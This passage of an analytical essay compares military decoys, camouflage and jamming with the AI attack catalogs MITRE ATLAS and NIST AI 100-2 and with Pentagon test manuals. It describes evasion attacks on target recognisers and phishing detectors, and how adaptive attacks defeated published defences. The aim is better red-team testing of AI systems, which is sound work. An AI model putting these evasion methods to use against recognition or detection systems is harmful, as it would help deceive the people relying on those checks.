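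The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe suggest that evasion does not require calculation, but the omission will lead a reader who starts from this history to think it does. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Those 100 come only from the uncertain cases, so they do not show how often such tricks succeed.

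### Matching the older countermeasures to the entries

| Older mechanism | Nearest place in ATLAS | Nearest place in NIST AI 100-2 | What the match loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets, tyres or a box, used without knowledge of the model | Manual Modification | Evasion | The attacker may need no model, no queries and no subtlety |
| Decoys that flood reviewers or draw fire | Physical Countermeasures; Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Evasion | The number of decoys per real target, and whether the enemy is short of weapons or analysts |
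| Noise jamming | Physical Countermeasures | Availability breakdown | Power, distance and the radar's processing gain |
| False radar images | Physical Environment Access | Evasion, through control of testing data | The attacker has to know the radar more than the model |
| Parking among similar vehicles | Evade AI Model | Evasion if deliberate, otherwise out of scope | How many similar vehicles are nearby |
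| Change of effect with range and weather | No field for it | Physically realisable attacks | Measured detection rates and ranges |
| Cost and duration | No field for it | No category | Whether the countermeasure is worth its price, and for how long |
| The opponent's reply | Mitigations | Mitigations and adaptive attacks | The order of the replies and the time between them |

The top row is the closest match. MITRE labels Manual Modification "Realized" and says that attackers may change an input by hand, using what they know of the model, and keep trying until they verify that it works. An army usually puts out nets without knowing the enemy's software and may never learn whether they worked. MITRE's general description of adversarial data is broader than NIST's because it includes missed detections and allows changes that a person would notice.

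Matching a countermeasure to a catalog entry loses the most information when the countermeasure works by flooding reviewers. The chaff entry correctly identifies wasted time as the harm, but a planner also needs to know how many decoys there are. In the earlier example of 20 vehicles and 60 decoys, a third of the reports were correct. With six decoys, the same software would give about 22 reports, 18 of them correct. The technique is the same in both cases, and whether it matters depends only on the number of decoys.

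MITRE's ATLAS catalog has an entry called Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker drives up the victim's computing bill. A cheap dummy that attracts an expensive missile works on the same principle, but an army has to buy, transport and guard its dummies, while a stream of automated queries costs the attacker almost nothing. A technique record in ATLAS has fields for a name, a description, references, dates, platforms and a maturity label. MITRE could include costs, ranges or durations in the description, but it has not done so for Physical Countermeasures.

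Vassilev and colleagues come closer to covering range and weather. They note that a pattern meant to fool an object detector has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera. They give no distances, though distance can decide whether a pattern works. RAND's patches stopped working when the drone climbed above roughly 100 feet.

The catalogs cover the opponent's reply better than the table might suggest. Vassilev and colleagues warn that researchers have often tested defences against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke them. One team got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing every new defence against an attacker who knows about it, a lesson the flare record also supports. In July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation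 that tells organisations to repeat their red-team exercises as threats change and to retest corrected systems. Neither catalog has a dated sequence like the one for flares and missile seekers, so readers can't use them to judge how long an advantage lasts.

### Whether the catalogs should cover more

MITRE mentions decoys, but only as one word in a list, and a reader learns almost nothing about them from it.

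Even that omission may not be a fault, because most people who use these catalogs protect office software, online services or identity checks, and would find a page of radar equations distracting. Camouflage has its own literature, including the U.S. Army's field manual, and electronic warfare has handbooks on jamming. Vassilev and colleagues say that they leave conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, do not cover failures such as inaccuracy when no attacker is involved, and do not survey the literature, which has grown by more than 11,354 papers since 2021. A taxonomy mainly supplies agreed names, and people do not normally expect it to include measurements.

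The argument that decoys are out of scope is weaker for ATLAS. MITRE includes phishing, malicious links and the purchase of web domains, which aren't specific to AI, because attackers use them to reach AI systems. Decoys qualify for the same reason. NIST's scope doesn't clearly exclude such countermeasures either. Vassilev and colleagues set aside attacks on the platform around a model, but a camouflage net changes the model's input, as do the spectacle frames and road-sign stickers they include.

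Camouflage manuals don't fill the gap, because they explain how to reduce contrast in a given band and which materials do it. They were written with sensors and human observers in mind, and the 1999 field manual predates the widespread use of deep networks. AI researchers test models, but mostly on digital files. Measurements like Lincoln Laboratory's, of a particular camouflage net against a particular recogniser, don't fit naturally into either literature, although they are what a military tester most needs.

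The absence of military cases from ATLAS is poor evidence that such attacks are rare. MITRE takes submissions from users, and many of its cases come from security companies and academic researchers who publish what they find. Armies have reason to keep both their successes and their failures secret.

The catalogs' thin coverage of physical deception does little harm to a bank or a software company. It matters for a military programme that treats the catalogs as complete, because the programme could test its system on many calculated changes to image files but never on a tank under a camouflage net.

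### The Pentagon's test manuals

The US Department of Defense defines evasion more broadly than NIST does. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it fails at its function or gives inaccurate results, and mentions fooling automated detection systems as one purpose. The manipulation does not have to be small, so a tank under a net, an inflatable tank and a forged radar echo all qualify.

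A Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testing to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider how attackers could exploit a system's sensing, data and model. The manual gives electronic attack as an example of what live-fire testing covers but does not mention decoys, camouflage, ATLAS or NIST AI 100-2. A test team could therefore meet the requirement using only altered image files or only inflatable tanks.

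Some of the rules would prevent failures in the older record. One requires testers to keep an independent test set that developers never see, that shares no examples with the training data, and that includes conditions unlike those in training. Such a set would be quite unlike the standard MSTAR test.

The rules on measurement leave more room for error. The department asks for metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the detection probability, and precision is the share of reports that are real. By the earlier odds formula, precision depends on how many decoys and vehicles the testers put in the field. With a $P_d$ of 0.9 and a $P_f$ of 0.6, a test with one decoy for every ten vehicles gives a precision of 94%. With three decoys per vehicle, the same system's precision falls to 33%, while its recall stays at 90%. A report that quotes 94% without stating the number of decoys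 therefore gives little evidence of how precise the system would be in war.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It therefore does not cover vision-language models that read radar images or drone video, or how words painted in a scene can mislead them.

The lack of the word "decoy" in the 2024 manual is not proof that testers ignore decoys, because instructions on them would belong in guidebooks or in the plans for individual tests, which are seldom public. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, explains that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook for testing during development that emphasises calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and teamwork between people and machines.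 The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that operate with few or no human controllers. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also issued a manual on cyber testing during development that applies to all its systems.

Some organizations do combine the two traditions. The Center for Countermeasures put inflatable decoys in front of drone teams in 2025, and RAND tested patches and reflectors against detection networks. Neither has published an error rate for decoys that a catalog could use.

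### A sample entry for decoys

The entry below is an illustration that neither MITRE nor NIST has published. It combines a catalog's description of a technique with the evidence a weapons tester would want, using results from earlier sections.

| Field | Illustrative entry: decoys against a target recogniser |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Objects that the recogniser declares to be targets dilute its correct reports and use up weapons or analysts' time |
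| Preconditions | The opponent can place objects in the search area and knows roughly which bands and resolution the sensor uses. It needs no access to the model |
| Evidence grade | Against algorithms: field data on ordinary vehicles, collected by outside evaluators, with no adaptation by either side. Against people: combat, poorly recorded |
| Measured effect | Algorithms of 2005 declared 50% of non-target vehicles to be targets, and 90% of those of similar size, when set to detect 90% of targets |
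| Contrary evidence | Bare reflectors scattered at random left a deep network's score unchanged at 57% in RAND's simulation |
| Cost | The decoy breaks even if it costs less than $P_f$ times the price of the weapon it attracts |
| Duration | Until someone examines the object closely. In Kosovo, reports more than six hours old seldom led to a successful strike |
| Known replies | A different type of sensor; a view from another angle; watching for movement; adding exposed decoys to the training set |
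| Answers to those replies | Heaters; several reflectors in a vehicle's pattern; more decoys; disguising the real vehicle as a decoy |
| Limits | No rate for purpose-built vehicle decoys against a deep network in the field. Ordinary lorries are a stand-in for them |

The evidence grade was the hardest field to fill in. On MITRE's scale, decoys would rate "Realized" because they have been used in war, although mostly against aircrews and analysts. Against software, they might rate only "Feasible" or "Demonstrated", depending on whether ordinary lorries count as decoys. A single grade would combine these cases, so the entry specifies who or what each result applies to.

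The 50% figure is also easy to misread because it comes from algorithms that are more than twenty years old, and their developers had mostly not trained them to reject lorries. A network trained on lorries and dummies could do much better, and one trained only on targets could do worse. The entry would need to include the date and type of recogniser for each result, and a new line whenever either side changed its method.
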